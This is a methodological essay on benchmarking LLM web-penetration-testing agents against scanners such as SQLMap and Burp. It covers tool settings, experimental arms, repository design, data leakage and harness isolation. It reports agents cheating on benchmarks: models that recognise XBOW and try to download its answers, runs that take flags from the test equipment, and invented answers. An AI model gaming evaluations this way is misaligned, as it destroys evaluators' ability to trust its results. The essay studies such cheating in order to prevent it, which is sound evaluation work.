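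Saved sessions and default answers can spoil a SQLMap baseline. SQLMap resumes from its saved session, so a second run may repeat the first run's findings without testing anything, unless the tester uses the option that clears the session. Unattended runs also accept the default answer to every prompt. In Dougherty's examples, once SQLMap had found one vulnerable parameter, the default was not to test the others, so a run could miss a second flaw in the same request. Testing each parameter in a separate run avoids this.

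Burp Scanner has many more settings. For the crawl, PortSwigger's *Crawl options* describes a maximum link depth, which limits how many clicks and form submissions the crawler will make from the start address. A low limit can leave deep pages untested. For the audit, PortSwigger's *Audit settings*, updated in August 2026, describes settings for speed, from fast to thorough, and for accuracy. The accuracy setting controls how often the scanner repeats a test when indirect signs, such as a delay, suggest a flaw. More repeats mean fewer false alarms but more missed flaws, so they suit a study that scores confirmation, while fewer repeats suit one that scores the search for suspicious inputs. If a paper says only "we ran Burp", readers can't tell how the settings affected the results.

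PortSwigger also provides a configuration for maximum coverage, which uses the widest set of payloads and insertion points and turns off the shortcuts that skip tests unlikely to succeed. It is a reasonable choice for a thorough run by testers who don't know Burp well. They should check the log afterwards, because some vulnerabilities counted as missed may be ones the scanner never finished testing for. A scan pauses when it reaches its time limit, and after repeated timeouts the scanner can skip the remaining tests at an insertion point. PortSwigger also warns that an underpowered machine can slow or stop a scan.

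There is no official standard configuration. When a customer asked for a recommended baseline, Uthman (2020), a PortSwigger support agent, replied that there was no specific one and suggested trying several, including the defaults. In *Rate of attack with top level --level and --risk*, SQLMap developer Bernardo D. A. G. (2011) advised a user to run the tool once at the defaults and once with level and risk at their maximum. He was helping the user estimate how many requests SQLMap would send, but the two runs also make a good baseline. The default run shows what an ordinary user gets, and the maximum run comes closer to what the tool can do. The maximum run also sends more requests, potentially thousands for a target with many parameters and no flaw, according to a second reply from Bernardo D. A. G.

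Expert tuning can include switching tests off. PortSwigger suggests, for example, that a tester who knows which database an application uses can disable the SQL injection tests for other databases. If the expert uses that information in a comparison, the agent should have it too. The safer method is to let the expert tune the tools on a separate set of practice applications, freeze the settings, and then run the tools on the test set. The people who write the agent's prompt should follow the same rule and have about the same number of hours. If they revise the prompt after every failure while SQLMap runs at level 1, the result will mostly reflect the difference in tuning effort.

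Study reports should also include exact versions, since the older SQLMap manual lists four risk values and the current help text lists three. Burp's AI features have to be off in any arm meant to run without a model. SQLMap can save its options to a configuration file, which is quick to publish.

### Specialists and combinations

SQLMap handles one kind of flaw, so its score depends heavily on what else is in the test set. The 30 applications that Bouchari and colleagues used cover 14 kinds, and only one is an ordinary SQL injection (another involves NoSQL, a different family of databases). If they had run SQLMap, it could have solved at most 1 of the 30, while their best agents solved 19 in at least one run. Yet they list blind SQL injection, where the database's answer isn't visible, among the tasks where the agents' failures clustered. SQLMap might have scored lowest on the whole set while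 solving a task that defeated the agents.

A study should therefore report a specialist tool's score twice, once on its own vulnerability class and once on the whole set. The class score shows whether an agent can replace SQLMap for SQL injection, but it is reliable only if the class contains many targets. The score on the whole set shows how much of a site's risk SQLMap leaves uncovered. A small shop owner who can afford only one product will care more about the score on the whole set.

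On a test set with several types of vulnerability, the agent should be compared with a combination of tools, because testers rarely rely on SQLMap alone. They might use ZAP or Burp Scanner to crawl the site and test for many kinds of flaw, SQLMap for suspected SQL injections, and Nuclei for known flaws in known products. An agent that outperforms each tool separately could still do worse than all of them together, because their strengths differ.

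Testers can credit a combination of tools with every flaw that at least one of them finds, but they must then also count every tool's false alarms, running time and licence fees against it. The designers should choose the tools in the combination before they see any results. Even a strong combination will struggle with the three business logic flaws in the 30 applications, where the program works as written but the business rules are wrong, because scanners have few fixed tests for them. An agent that does better on these flaws has a real advantage, and a breakdown of the results by class will show it.

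Adding up each tool's separate results understates what the tools can do together. Dougherty fed SQLMap addresses from ZAP, and SQLMap can also read a proxy's log directly. A short script can automate this without an LLM.

### Isolating the model's contribution

Suppose an agent that can call SQLMap beats Burp Scanner. The model may have reasoned well, or SQLMap may have done the work, or the gain may come simply from running a crawler and SQLMap in sequence. Four arms, meaning four groups in the same experiment, can separate these explanations:

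| Arm | What decides the next step | What does the testing |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional tools alone | Each tool's own rules | Each tool, separately |
| Agent without the tools | The model | Requests and code that the model writes |
| Agent with the tools | The same model | The model's own requests, plus the tools |
| Fixed script | A sequence that somebody wrote beforehand | The same tools the agent may call |

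Suppose the targets contain 60 SQL injections. Starting from the home page, the best single tool confirms 24, the agent without tools 33, the fixed script 38 and the agent with tools 45. Reporting only that the agent with tools found 21 more flaws than the best single tool would overstate the model's contribution, because the script, which has no model, accounts for 14 of those and the model's steering adds 7. The agent without tools finds more than the best single tool but fewer than the script. A site owner might reasonably conclude that the model can't yet replace the conventional tools but operates them somewhat better than a script does.

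Subtracting the script's score from the agent's is a fair measure of what the model adds only if the script is well written. A script that doesn't log in, or that leaves SQLMap at level 1, will make the model's contribution look larger than it is. Whoever writes the script should have the same practice applications and roughly the same time as whoever writes the agent's prompt.

Swapping the model inside an unchanged harness is also useful, but it only shows how much the choice of model matters. Bouchari and colleagues' simplest agent solved 9 of the 30 tasks with GPT-4.1 and 19 with GPT-5. The harness was the same, so the improvement came from the better model. This comparison doesn't show how many of the 19 tasks a script with no model would have solved.

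The arms that include an agent need a rule about which tools it may call. Lovelace and colleagues, for example, barred both of their PentestGPT systems from using end-to-end scanners such as Nessus and OpenVAS, which carry out most of an assessment unaided. The systems could use a targeted tool after finding a specific weak point, for instance SQLMap on an injection point or a public exploit for a named CVE. The ban makes the agent do the searching and planning itself, because otherwise it could run Nessus, copy its report and get credit for the findings.

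These agents could still call SQLMap despite the ban, so they aren't standalone, and both systems would go in the third arm of the table. The newer system, running Claude Opus 4.8, solved all three machines in every counted run, while the older one, running Kimi K2.5, solved one and stalled on the other two. The study can't isolate the model's contribution because, as Lovelace and colleagues acknowledge, the model, the harness, the degree of autonomy and the memory design all changed together.

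A rule about which tools the agent may use should name both programs and features. "ZAP allowed" is too vague, because ZAP's spider only crawls a site while its active scan does much of an assessment by itself. For the arm without tools, uninstalling them is more reliable than telling the agent in the prompt not to use them, and researchers can check the command logs to see whether it downloaded them again.

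### A completed protocol for SQL injection

The protocol below applies these choices to one comparison. The numbers of targets, runs and hours are examples that a laboratory would adjust to its budget. The limit of eight hours per application is generous because SQLMap's thorough settings are slow. The main result compares the agent with tools to the fixed script, to isolate what the model adds.

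| Item | Choice |
|---|---|
| Question | Does a model steering conventional tools confirm more SQL injections than a script running the same tools? |
| Job | Find and confirm. Suspicions earn nothing, and copying out data earns nothing extra. |
| Unit | One vulnerable parameter, which the ground truth identifies by page, request type and name. |
| Targets | 30 applications with 60 known SQL injections, some behind a login and some in cookies or headers, plus a repaired copy of each application. Six other applications for practice and tuning. |
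| Start A: search | Home address, one ordinary user account, and the API description if there is one. |
| Start B: location known | The saved request that contains the flaw, a working login, and the parameter's name. |
| Withheld from every arm | Source code, CVE IDs, flaw descriptions, database type and internet access. The agent's prompt states that some targets may have no flaw. |
| Arm 1: tools alone | SQLMap and Burp Scanner, separately. From start A, each does its own crawl. |
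| Arm 2: agent without tools | Browser, command line and Python. No SQLMap, Burp, ZAP, Nuclei or Metasploit on the machine. |
| Arm 3: agent with tools | The same model, prompt and harness as arm 2, plus SQLMap and ZAP's spiders. No end-to-end scanner, including ZAP's active scan. |
| Arm 4: fixed script | ZAP's spiders log in and crawl. The script sends every parameter they find to SQLMap. From start B it skips the crawl. |
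| SQLMap settings, arms 1 and 4 | Version 1.10.6. One default run (level 1, risk 1) and one thorough run (level 5, risk 3). Unattended, saved session cleared, one parameter per run. When SQLMap does its own crawl, a second pass tests each request it flagged, one parameter at a time. |
| Burp settings, arm 1 | Exact version on record. One default run and one maximum-coverage run, with the login supplied and session upkeep on for start A. All AI features off. |
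| Tuning | Practice applications only, with 20 hours of expert time each for the tools, the script and the agent. Settings and prompts frozen before the first test run. |
| Limits | Eight hours per application in every arm, and $10 of model use per application in arms 2 and 3. |
| Repeats and resets | Five runs per agent arm and three per tool arm, with a freshly built application and database each time. |
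| Oracle (the check that decides whether a report counts) | An automatic replay of the reported test. The effect must appear on the vulnerable copy and not on the repaired one. |
| Main comparison | Arm 3 against arm 4 with thorough settings, from start A. |
| Other comparisons | Arm 2 against arm 1 from start B, for whether the model can replace SQLMap. Start A against start B within each arm, for the cost of searching. |
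| Published with the results | Configuration files, prompts, the script, command logs, and a list of unfinished scans. |

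## What a shared repository of vulnerabilities needs

The SQL injection protocol calls for 30 applications with 60 known flaws, a repaired copy of each application, and six more applications for practice. Sharing them in a repository would let other teams repeat the study or test newer agents on the same flaws, as long as the applications still work when those teams download them. Several public collections already exist, and their failures show most of what such a repository needs.

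### Targets that keep working

XBOW, a company that sells an AI testing agent, released 104 deliberately vulnerable web applications in November 2024. According to Waisman (2024), in *XBOW validation benchmarks*, the company hired several penetration-testing firms to build them and gave the firms only a list of flaw types to cover. Each application runs in containers, sealed packages that hold a program and the system files it needs. A build script downloads and assembles the parts.

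In April 2026, the developers of another testing agent ran those scripts on a clean machine. According to pwnkit's *how to read an ai pentest benchmark leaderboard* (2026), 39 of the 104 failed, 36 of them for the same reason. The scripts requested packages from an old release of Debian Linux, which Debian had moved to an archive server. In another case, a newer installer refused a package because of a known flaw that the target was meant to contain.

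Changing one address in the scripts would fix 36 of the broken targets in XBOW, but scores aren't comparable until everyone makes the same repairs. On the unrepaired collection, pwnkit's agent solved 45 targets, which is 43% of all 104 or 69% of the 65 that built. Dhakal and colleagues repaired about 40 targets before their runs, so their copy of XBOW differs from the published one.

Some targets build without trouble but no longer contain the flaw. *Introducing Apex* (2026) announced Argus, a collection of 60 applications from Pensar, which makes a testing agent called Apex. ProjectDiscovery found that some of Argus's scripts fetched the latest version of a component, where the developers had already fixed the flaw. For one target, the vulnerable version of the image-processing program ImageMagick had also disappeared from the registry that supplied it, so any agent attacking that target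 would have failed, however capable it was.

Naming an exact version of every component keeps vulnerabilities from being silently fixed, but only while somebody still hosts that version. *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) packages 40 critical flaws in real web applications, and *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) adds new targets in the same format under stricter rules. Each build downloads the application from a fixed address and, where the source provides a SHA-256 digest, uses it to check that the file hasn't changed. The collection stores no application files, which avoids distributing vulnerable software but leaves every target dependent on somebody else's server. The maintainers of a repository meant to last for years should probably keep their own copy of each component whose license allows it.

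A successful build doesn't prove that the flaw works. pwnkit describes an XBOW target that builds normally but fails when the application runs. To catch such cases, ProjectDiscovery ran Argus's own exploit scripts against every target before each evaluation, and found several faults that would otherwise have counted as agent failures. Tarun Koyalwar, a researcher there, discarded six of the 60 Argus targets as broken and kept 54 for the audit he describes in *Watching Agents Work*.

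One run can also spoil a target for the next. ProjectDiscovery reports that about nine of the 60 Argus targets were contaminated after a single run, for example because an agent had changed the administrator's password or left a stored XSS script behind. The order in which the agent and the scanners run would then affect the result. *CyberEvolver* (2026) describes a less visible problem in a hacking-contest challenge, where repeated connections left processes running until the container could run out of memory. The reset script should therefore rebuild the containers and the database from scratch, because a script that only undoes known changes will miss others. Each target also needs its own network, because stuck agents have attacked neighboring targets.

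### Deciding which flaw a tool found

XBOW and Argus both count a target as solved when the agent retrieves a hidden string, called a flag. A correct flag proves that the agent obtained the string, but not how. When Koyalwar read the logs behind his Argus scores, he found that half of all solves had left the intended path, some of them through a different but real exploit. On six targets, an agent got the flag without exploiting anything, in one case by making an ordinary purchase. A penetration tester's client would want to hear about an unexpected real flaw, but counting it in a comparison on the same vulnerabilities gives the agent credit for a flaw that wasn't on the scanner's list of targets.

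Each entry has to record the flaw's class and exact location. Conde and colleagues warn that an entry can be so vague that any report of the same class seems to match, or so specific that a valid report fails to match because it reached the flaw by another route. For most injection flaws, the page, the request type and the parameter's name give about the right level of detail. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), which tests agents on 110 flaws in 15 real web applications, compares the address in the agent's proof with the address in a reference proof. This is slightly too coarse, because one page can have two vulnerable parameters.

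A patched copy of each system gives stronger proof that an exploit used the intended flaw. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) collected 40 flaws that had earned their finders a reward, from 25 open-source systems. One of the systems is Lunary, a platform for AI developers, where a user could delete another user's project because the code never checked who owned it. The researchers wrote a patch that adds the check. An agent's exploit counts if it deletes the project on the vulnerable version and fails on the patched one, because the two versions differ only in that flaw. When a system has several known flaws, the evaluator makes a separate patched version for each, and the version on which the exploit fails shows which flaw it used.

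The repaired copy needs testing too, because a patch that simply switched off the shop's search page would stop every exploit and appear to work. Zhang and colleagues therefore check that tests of normal behavior, such as logging in and creating a project, still pass after the repair. They run each test several times and fix or remove any that give inconsistent results. Even official patches need checking. Work with *CyberGym* (2025), a collection of 1,507 real flaws in 188 software projects, led to the discovery of 18 patches that hadn't fully fixed the original problem.

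Repaired copies can also be used to measure false alarms, but only at places where a flaw used to be. Scanners raise false alarms for other reasons, such as a page that is slow whatever the input or that prints something resembling a database error. The repository needs harmless pages like these, and enough of them to support a claim about the false-alarm rate. If a tool raises no alarm on *n* independent harmless parameters, the 95% upper confidence bound on its false-alarm rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). That is 4.9% for the 60 repaired parameters in the protocol and 1.0% for 300 harmless parameters. Real applications contain hundreds of safe parameters, but somebody has to check that they are safe.

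### Which tools can take part

In the April 2024 study, Fang and colleagues scored ZAP and Metasploit at 0% on a benchmark that included flaws they couldn't run the tools on. A repository can prevent this by recording which of the four jobs each tool could do on each entry. Dhakal and colleagues count six targets tagged as SQL injection among XBOW's 104, so readers could see from the record that SQLMap could solve at most about 6% of the benchmark.

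The maintainers should fill in this record from the tools' documentation before anyone runs a test, because seeing the results first would tempt them to mark a tool's failures as "not applicable". Entries for Nuclei and Metasploit also need a date, because volunteers can publish new templates and modules at any time.

### One complete entry

Existing datasets store much of this information. *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) recorded each flaw's CVE ID, description, affected files, functions and line numbers, and the exact version of the source code. The Stanford AIMS Lab lists BountyBench items by repository, vulnerable version, class, CVE ID and severity. The entry below, for an invented online shop, adds the information needed to compare agents with conventional tools. It contains no exploit.

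| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Entry | SHOP-017, version 3 |
| Application | Invented online shop written in PHP, with a MariaDB database, 42 pages and 118 parameters |
| Origin | Written for the repository, so it has no CVE ID. Public since 10 March 2026. |
| Components | Exact version and SHA-256 digest of all 14 components, with copies in the repository's own store |
| Class | SQL injection (CWE-89 in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a standard list of weakness types) |
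| Visible effect | No database errors. The page changes depending on whether an inserted condition is true. |
| Location for scoring | Search page, GET request, parameter "q" |
| Location in the code | search.php, function find_products, line 88. Withheld from every arm. |
| How to reach it | One link from the home page, no login, no JavaScript |
| Start A (search) | Home address and one ordinary customer account |
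| Start B (location known) | Saved search request, with "q" named |
| Repaired copy | Same version and data. The only change is that the search term now reaches the database separately from the command. |
| Normal behavior, both copies | A search for "kettle" lists three products, a customer can log in, and an order goes through. |
| Look-alike 1 | Category page, parameter "cat". Odd input produces a message that looks like a database error, but the command is safe. |
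| Look-alike 2 | Order-tracking page, parameter "no". Every reply takes a random time of up to six seconds. |
| Other known flaws | None as of 1 September 2026 |
| Oracle | Replays the reported test ten times on fresh copies. The effect must appear every time on the vulnerable copy and never on the repaired one. |
| Reset | Deletes the containers, rebuilds them from the store, reloads the database and generates new secrets |
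| Health check | Weekly and before every run. The reference test must work on the vulnerable copy and fail on the repaired one. |
| SQLMap | Can confirm and exploit. Can search only with its link-following option on. |
| Burp Scanner, ZAP | Can find, recognize and confirm |
| Nuclei, Metasploit | No template or module for this shop as of 1 September 2026 |
| LLM agent | Can attempt all four jobs |
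| Reference test | Held by the maintainers |
| Canary | A unique random string in every public file, for detecting whether a model trained on the entry |

The look-alikes test for particular shortcuts. A scanner that treats any slow reply as an injection will wrongly flag the order-tracking page, and so will an agent that tries a delay once and reports success. The other 115 parameters count as harmless until someone shows otherwise, so three applications of this size would supply more than the 300 harmless parameters calculated above. If a tester proves a new flaw, the maintainers add it and raise the version number.

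Fields like these should be machine-readable. The small benchmark in *Towards Optimal Agentic Architectures for Offensive Security Tasks* (2026) uses scripts to check that its descriptions of the targets match the containers it starts. This catches cases where someone updates one and forgets the other.

### How the existing collections compare

OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, publishes three of the four older collections below: WebGoat, Juice Shop and the OWASP Benchmark. The fourth is Damn Vulnerable Web Application (DVWA).

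| Collection | Size | How it decides success | Repaired copies | Harmless look-alikes | Suits conventional tools? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DVWA | One PHP application, with a page for each flaw type | The tester judges | Yes, its "impossible" level | The same pages | Yes, with a login |
| WebGoat | One Java teaching application | Lessons mark themselves complete | No | No | Partly |
| Juice Shop | One Node.js application, 110 challenges | Built-in scoreboard | No | No | Partly, as scanners don't aim at its challenges |
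| OWASP Benchmark | One Java application, over 2,000 small test cases | Published answer list | No | Yes, in large numbers | Yes, this is its purpose |
| XBOW | 104 applications, 26 categories | Flag | No | No | SQLMap on a few targets |
| Argus | 60 applications | Flag | No | Only false flags | SQLMap on a few targets |
| CVE-Bench | 40 critical flaws | Grader checks for eight kinds of harm | No | No | SQLMap and Metasploit on some targets |
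| BountyBench | 25 systems, 40 flaws | Vulnerable against patched version | Yes | No | Only with a script that turns alerts into runnable tests |
| CyberGym | 1,507 flaws, 188 projects | Vulnerable against patched version | Yes | No | No, it isn't a web collection |

None of them meets every requirement. Those that suit scanners best are the oldest, and their answers are easy to find. Cobalt's *We Scored 99% on AI Pentesting Benchmarks* argues that applications like these, with public answer keys, end up in the training data of new models. Cobalt sells penetration tests done by people, so it has a reason to play down automated benchmarks, but the worry is sensible. The figure of 110 challenges for Juice Shop also comes from a vendor, Ridge Security, in *why your agentic ai pentester is probably just a fancy scanner*.

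The OWASP Benchmark is the only one designed around false alarms, but its test cases are small and separate, so it is a poor test of how well a tool searches a site. It would suit start B of the protocol better than start A.

*CVE-Bench* is the closest to realistic web testing among the collections with an automatic grader. The grader accepts any of eight results, such as reading a secret database table, creating a file on the server or logging in as the administrator, however the agent achieves it. ZAP would score zero, as on any exploitation benchmark. Zhu and colleagues forbid brute-force password guessing, so a fair run of Metasploit would have to leave out the modules that do this.

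BountyBench and CyberGym have the best checks, but both give the agent the source code, which none of the five conventional tools reads. CyberGym's size is also a drawback. *Feyospace-v1* (2026), a report on training security models, uses all 1,507 tasks for its headline scores but only a 200-task subset during development, because full runs take too many resources. A large repository should publish an official subset, or each team will pick its own.

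XBOW and Argus differ mainly in the kinds of applications they contain. Pensar says it built Argus because XBOW is 70% PHP and has no race conditions, attacks on cloud systems or long chains of flaws. The 70% may refer to lines of code, since pwnkit's list of broken XBOW targets alone includes 30 built on Python. In Argus, 40% of the applications use Node.js and another 25% consist of several connected services. Long chains test agents well but are a poor basis for comparing them with SQLMap, which can carry out at most one step.

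### The labor, and who does it

Zhu and colleagues spent 5 to 24 hours setting up and exploiting each flaw in CVE-Bench, or 200 to 960 hours for all 40, not counting the flaws they tried and could not reproduce. Zhang and colleagues explain that the work is slow because bug reports often leave out steps, the finished exploit has to run in the agent's environment as well as the researcher's, and researchers have to write a patch for any flaw that lacks an official one. Each entry would take longer in a repository that also included repaired copies and look-alikes.

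Filtering also removes most candidates. Liu and colleagues started with 744 web flaws disclosed after 2024. Removing projects larger than 30 megabytes left 224, of which 80 affected a web application and had source code available. The size limit makes the work manageable, but it removes the large applications in which searching is hardest.

Agents might take over some of this labor. In a study from October 2025, Liu and colleagues gave three agents, each with three different models, the source code and CVE description of every flaw, and asked them to set up the application, locate the flaw and demonstrate it. The best combination, OpenHands with Claude Sonnet 4, completed all three steps for 22.5% of the flaws within three tries. The best single-try result was 13.8%, from OpenHands with GPT-4.1. Setting up the application was an early obstacle that agents overcame only 20% to 39% of the time,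 even as a separate task. OpenHands with Claude Sonnet 4 reproduced none of the SQL injections. Liu and colleagues attribute this partly to the databases that such applications need and partly to logins, since they had barred the agents from using a browser.

These models are more than a year old, and current ones would very likely do better, but the study still shows which steps are difficult. In the separate exploit-writing task, OpenHands with Claude Sonnet 4 wrote code that ran for 70% of the flaws but triggered the flaw for only 21%. A maintainer who accepts agent-built entries because the scripts run without errors would add many targets that don't work.

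A shared repository also needs someone to keep repairing it year after year. The Trendshift aggregator's page *xbow-engineering/validation-benchmarks* listed two contributors to the XBOW collection in November 2026. Others have made their own repaired versions, and not all of these are equivalent. According to pwnkit, some forks change only the build scripts, while a company's own fork typically also removes comments, renames variables or rewrites hints. Removing hints may well improve the test, but the fork's scores then apply to a different collection.

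Companies that sell testing agents released both the XBOW and Argus collections, and each announced its own agent's results at the same time. This isn't evidence of cheating, and there would be fewer public targets without these companies. But a company that designs the targets, as Pensar did, or chooses the flaw types for others to build, as XBOW did, will naturally favor problems it has thought about. It has little reason to include many plain SQL injections, which SQLMap handles well. University groups have less at stake commercially, but their students graduate and their grants end. A foundation such as OWASP would be a more natural host, with paid maintainers, numbered releases and an open process in which the developers of SQLMap, ZAP and the agents can all object to an entry. Some of the funding would probably have to come from the companies under test.

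### Leakage and saturation

ProjectDiscovery reports that its agent, Neo, solved 98 of the 104 XBOW targets, and calls the benchmark largely saturated. It also says that some open-source models identified the benchmark as XBOW and tried to download its public source code instead of attacking the application.

Cutting off the internet stops that kind of lookup, but it doesn't stop a model from recalling what it read in training. To limit this, XBOW put a canary in the files and asked developers not to train on them. It also didn't publish official solutions, so Bouchari and colleagues had to solve 30 targets by hand to get reference answers. When the targets were released in November 2024, Waisman guaranteed that they had never appeared in any model's training data. Even if that was true, the guarantee can't cover models trained since.

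Koyalwar suspects that saturation comes more from better models than from leakage. He points out that his agents got no source code, hints or descriptions, and that every deployment had a new flag. The new flags do little to rule out leakage, because a model that has memorized how to reach a flag will reach it even if the string changes. Dhakal and colleagues concede the same about their own random flags.

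Two vendor announcements give better evidence for Koyalwar's view. Pensar's post announcing Argus included tests of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, so the model existed before the announcement. In ProjectDiscovery's later run, Haiku 4.5 solved 33 of the 60 targets. Unless the Argus files were public long before the announcement, the model can't have learned the answers in training. Its training data may have described very similar flaws, but human testers have read about such flaws too.

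Leakage is a bigger problem when comparing agents with scanners than when comparing agents with each other, because it helps only the agents. An agent's model may have memorized XBOW solutions from its training data, which SQLMap cannot do. Developers can also tune a scanner on public targets, but that takes deliberate effort. Saturation matters less for this comparison. A collection still separates an agent that solves nearly everything from a scanner that solves 40%. Saturation becomes a problem when both confirm almost every flaw, leaving only a handful to distinguish them.

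Maintainers have several defenses against remembered answers, some of which limit openness more than others. New random flags don't limit it at all, and they also help detect invented answers. ProjectDiscovery caught three or four that way. Maintainers can also alter each target without changing its flaw, for example by renaming pages and parameters and rearranging the code, which makes remembered answers less useful. Everything can stay public, but somebody has to check that each variant is as hard as the original.

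A private set is the strongest defense against models recalling answers from their training data, but outsiders can't check it for mistakes. Had Argus been private, nobody outside Pensar could have reported that some of its targets were broken. A private set also becomes less private with use, because testing a commercial model sends the application's pages through the model provider's servers. A workable compromise is to keep a set private for a year or so, publish it in full with its results, and replace it.

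Flaws published after a model's training data ends can be public from the start, but later models may have seen them in training. CVE-Bench's flaws date from May and June 2024, and few models in use now have training data that stops before then. New flaws also put Metasploit and Nuclei at a disadvantage, because nobody has had time to write modules or templates for them. A study that uses new flaws should report this disadvantage or test those two tools only on older entries.

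Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves*, propose updating the tasks in a security benchmark as the real mix of software and flaws changes, much as a consumer price index updates its basket of goods. They suggest combining a stable set of tasks, for tracking progress over years, with a live set from recent disclosures. As a warning, they cite intrusion detection data sets that researchers used for over a decade, although the data was obsolete within two years. The stable set would also help in comparisons with conventional tools. SQLMap changes slowly, so a sudden jump in its score on the stable set would suggest that a target has broken or that somebody has changed the settings.

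Abdelnabi and colleagues also suggest hiding random values in parts of the test system that no honest solver would read. If one appears in an agent's output, the score is invalid. Before a release, the maintainers could spend up to a fixed budget, such as $10,000, on an agent that tries to cheat. These measures are worthwhile because Koyalwar found that several runs had taken the flag from the test equipment instead of the target.

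### Which flaws to include

A repository can include flaws in proportion to how often they occur or in equal numbers per class, such as 30 each of SQL injection, XSS, and broken access control, where one user can reach another's data or functions. The choice can reverse the result of a comparison.

| | SQL injection | XSS | Broken access control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent confirms | 24 of 30 | 21 of 30 | 15 of 30 |
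| Conventional tools confirm | 27 of 30 | 21 of 30 | 3 of 30 |

With the three classes of flaw weighted equally, the agent confirms 67% of flaws and the tools 57%. If SQL injections made up half of the flaws in practice, XSS 40% and access control 10%, the tools would lead by 74% to 73%. If access control made up 60% and the other two classes 20% each, the agent would lead by 60% to 38%. Only the weights change between these calculations, while the agent's and the tools' results on each class stay the same.

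It is better to collect equal numbers of flaws from each class, because a class with three entries supports no conclusion. Readers can then weight the classes to fit their own site. This is harder with a repository that matches real frequencies, because its rare classes will have too few entries. Equal numbers can still be too small. The benchmark in *Towards Optimal Agentic Architectures* has 20 targets, each with a different class of flaw, so if an agent fails the only SQL injection target, nobody can tell whether the agent is bad at SQL injection or the application was unusually hard.

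Nobody knows how common each type of flaw really is. The CVE catalogue covers public products and leaves out private sites like the booking system. CVE-Bench includes only critical flaws from the catalogue that were published within about six weeks and affect free, open-source web applications. Penetration-testing firms see private sites, but only those of companies that pay for tests. Cobalt, one such firm, reports that access control is the second most common type of flaw in its web tests, which suggests that the example's weights favoring the agent are closer to its customers' situation. Choosing defensible weights would require several such sources.

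### Whether to publish the exploits

If an entry includes a working exploit, anyone can run it to check whether the target is broken, as ProjectDiscovery did with the scripts that come with all 60 Argus applications. Without an exploit, a team whose agent and scanners all fail can't tell whether the target is hard or broken. Publishing the exploit also lets outsiders verify that the flaw is the one the entry describes.

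*CyberGym-E2E* (2026), a benchmark that covers finding, demonstrating and patching flaws, acknowledges that such work could make attacks easier. It argues that developing safeguards requires open evaluation of what AI systems can do, and that the benchmark also rewards repair. This is a good argument for publishing tasks and scores, but a weaker one for publishing exploits, because the maintainers can check targets privately and release only the verdicts.

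Publishing an exploit for a real product endangers every installation that hasn't been updated, including those of people who have never heard of the benchmark. It also gives the next generation of models the answer. The second problem applies equally to invented applications, whose exploits are otherwise harmless because nobody runs the software.

Researchers differ in how much they publish. Zhang and colleagues published their code and the logs of their runs. Dhakal and colleagues released a table of results for each attempt and two edited logs, but withheld the full logs to avoid distributing a collection of attack payloads. *AgentCyberRange* includes 18 previously undisclosed flaws, and even their locations are sensitive until the developers have had time to fix them.

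Withholding the exploit protects less than it appears to if the repository publishes a repaired copy, because comparing the two versions shows exactly what changed. When no public exploit existed for a flaw in CVE-Bench, Zhu and colleagues wrote one from the description and any available patch. This work was included in the 5 to 24 hours they spent on each entry, and models are getting better at it. Withholding the exploit for a real flaw would therefore delay a skilled person by perhaps a few days, which might still deter a casual attacker.

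The maintainers could publish the target, the location, the health-check results and the oracle. They could give the exploits for real products only to research teams that identify themselves and agree not to pass them on. If the oracle works by replaying the tester's report, it doesn't need to contain an exploit. Exploits for flaws that the maintainers planted in invented applications don't need this restriction, and the maintainers can publish them when they retire the entries.

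## Running both sides under equal conditions

Even with working targets and frozen settings, a study can favor one side by how it runs the tests. An agent and a scanner can follow the same steps in each run, but limits on time, money and requests affect them very differently. An agent's results also usually vary more from run to run than a scanner's.

### One run from start to finish

Each run starts with a newly built copy of the application and its database, and a health check that the flaw still works. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, Erdem (2026) ran agents 400 times against the same deliberately vulnerable server but rebuilt it only for each batch, so changes from one run could have affected the next. Scanners can also alter their targets. ZAP's developers warn that an application may change during a scan because it stores the attack payloads. In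 *SpiderSapien*, Olsson, Eriksson and colleagues (2026) report that their scanner, which uses a language model to fill in forms, tried to update a photo gallery called Piwigo in the middle of a scan and broke it. That run found two XSS flaws in Piwigo, compared with five in their first run.

The harness then plants a new random flag. In the XBOW study by Dhakal and colleagues, the harness counted a run as solved only if the transcript contained a string with the same hash (a short fingerprint computed from the text) as the planted flag. For SQL injection, the flag can go into a database table that the application never shows to visitors. SQLMap would then print the flag when it copies out the table and get the same credit as an agent. In a study that scores confirmation, success depends on the oracle's replay, and the flag is only an extra check.

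Next, the harness puts the agent or scanner on a network that reaches only the target. Dhakal and colleagues ran each agent in a software jail that exposed the target's web address but hid the host machine and its container controls. They acknowledge that their released data can't show every network destination the agents tried, so a study should log outgoing connections as well as block them. The agent needs no internet access if the harness calls the model from outside the jail. Burp Scanner finds some flaws by making the target contact a server that PortSwigger runs. Isolation blocks that contact, so the network needs a private copy of the server.

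During the run, the harness enforces the limits and records what each tool does. For each agent, Dhakal and colleagues kept the output, commands, intermediate files, token counts, cost, tool calls, duration and exit status. A scanner's record should include its settings file, its findings with their times, and the tests it skipped. The target's server log records requests from both the agent and the scanner, and gives the only request count comparable between them.

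Erdem's study shows why the logs have to be complete. An early draft reported that Claude Sonnet 4 refused to continue in 42% of runs. When Erdem read the full logs, the refusals turned out to be errors from Anthropic's overloaded servers, which had cut short 39 of the model's 100 runs. The other 61 all succeeded. Researchers should decide beforehand to repeat any run interrupted by an outage or a scanner crash. Logs also reveal shortcuts. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, writes in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that its staff read transcripts by hand before publishing any capability score.

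After the run, the harness copies the logs off the machine and destroys the target. Researchers should shuffle the order of agent and scanner runs so that temporary problems at a model provider or changes to the test machine don't affect only one side. Dhakal and colleagues ran their models one after another and list this among the study's weaknesses.

### Which side each limit favors

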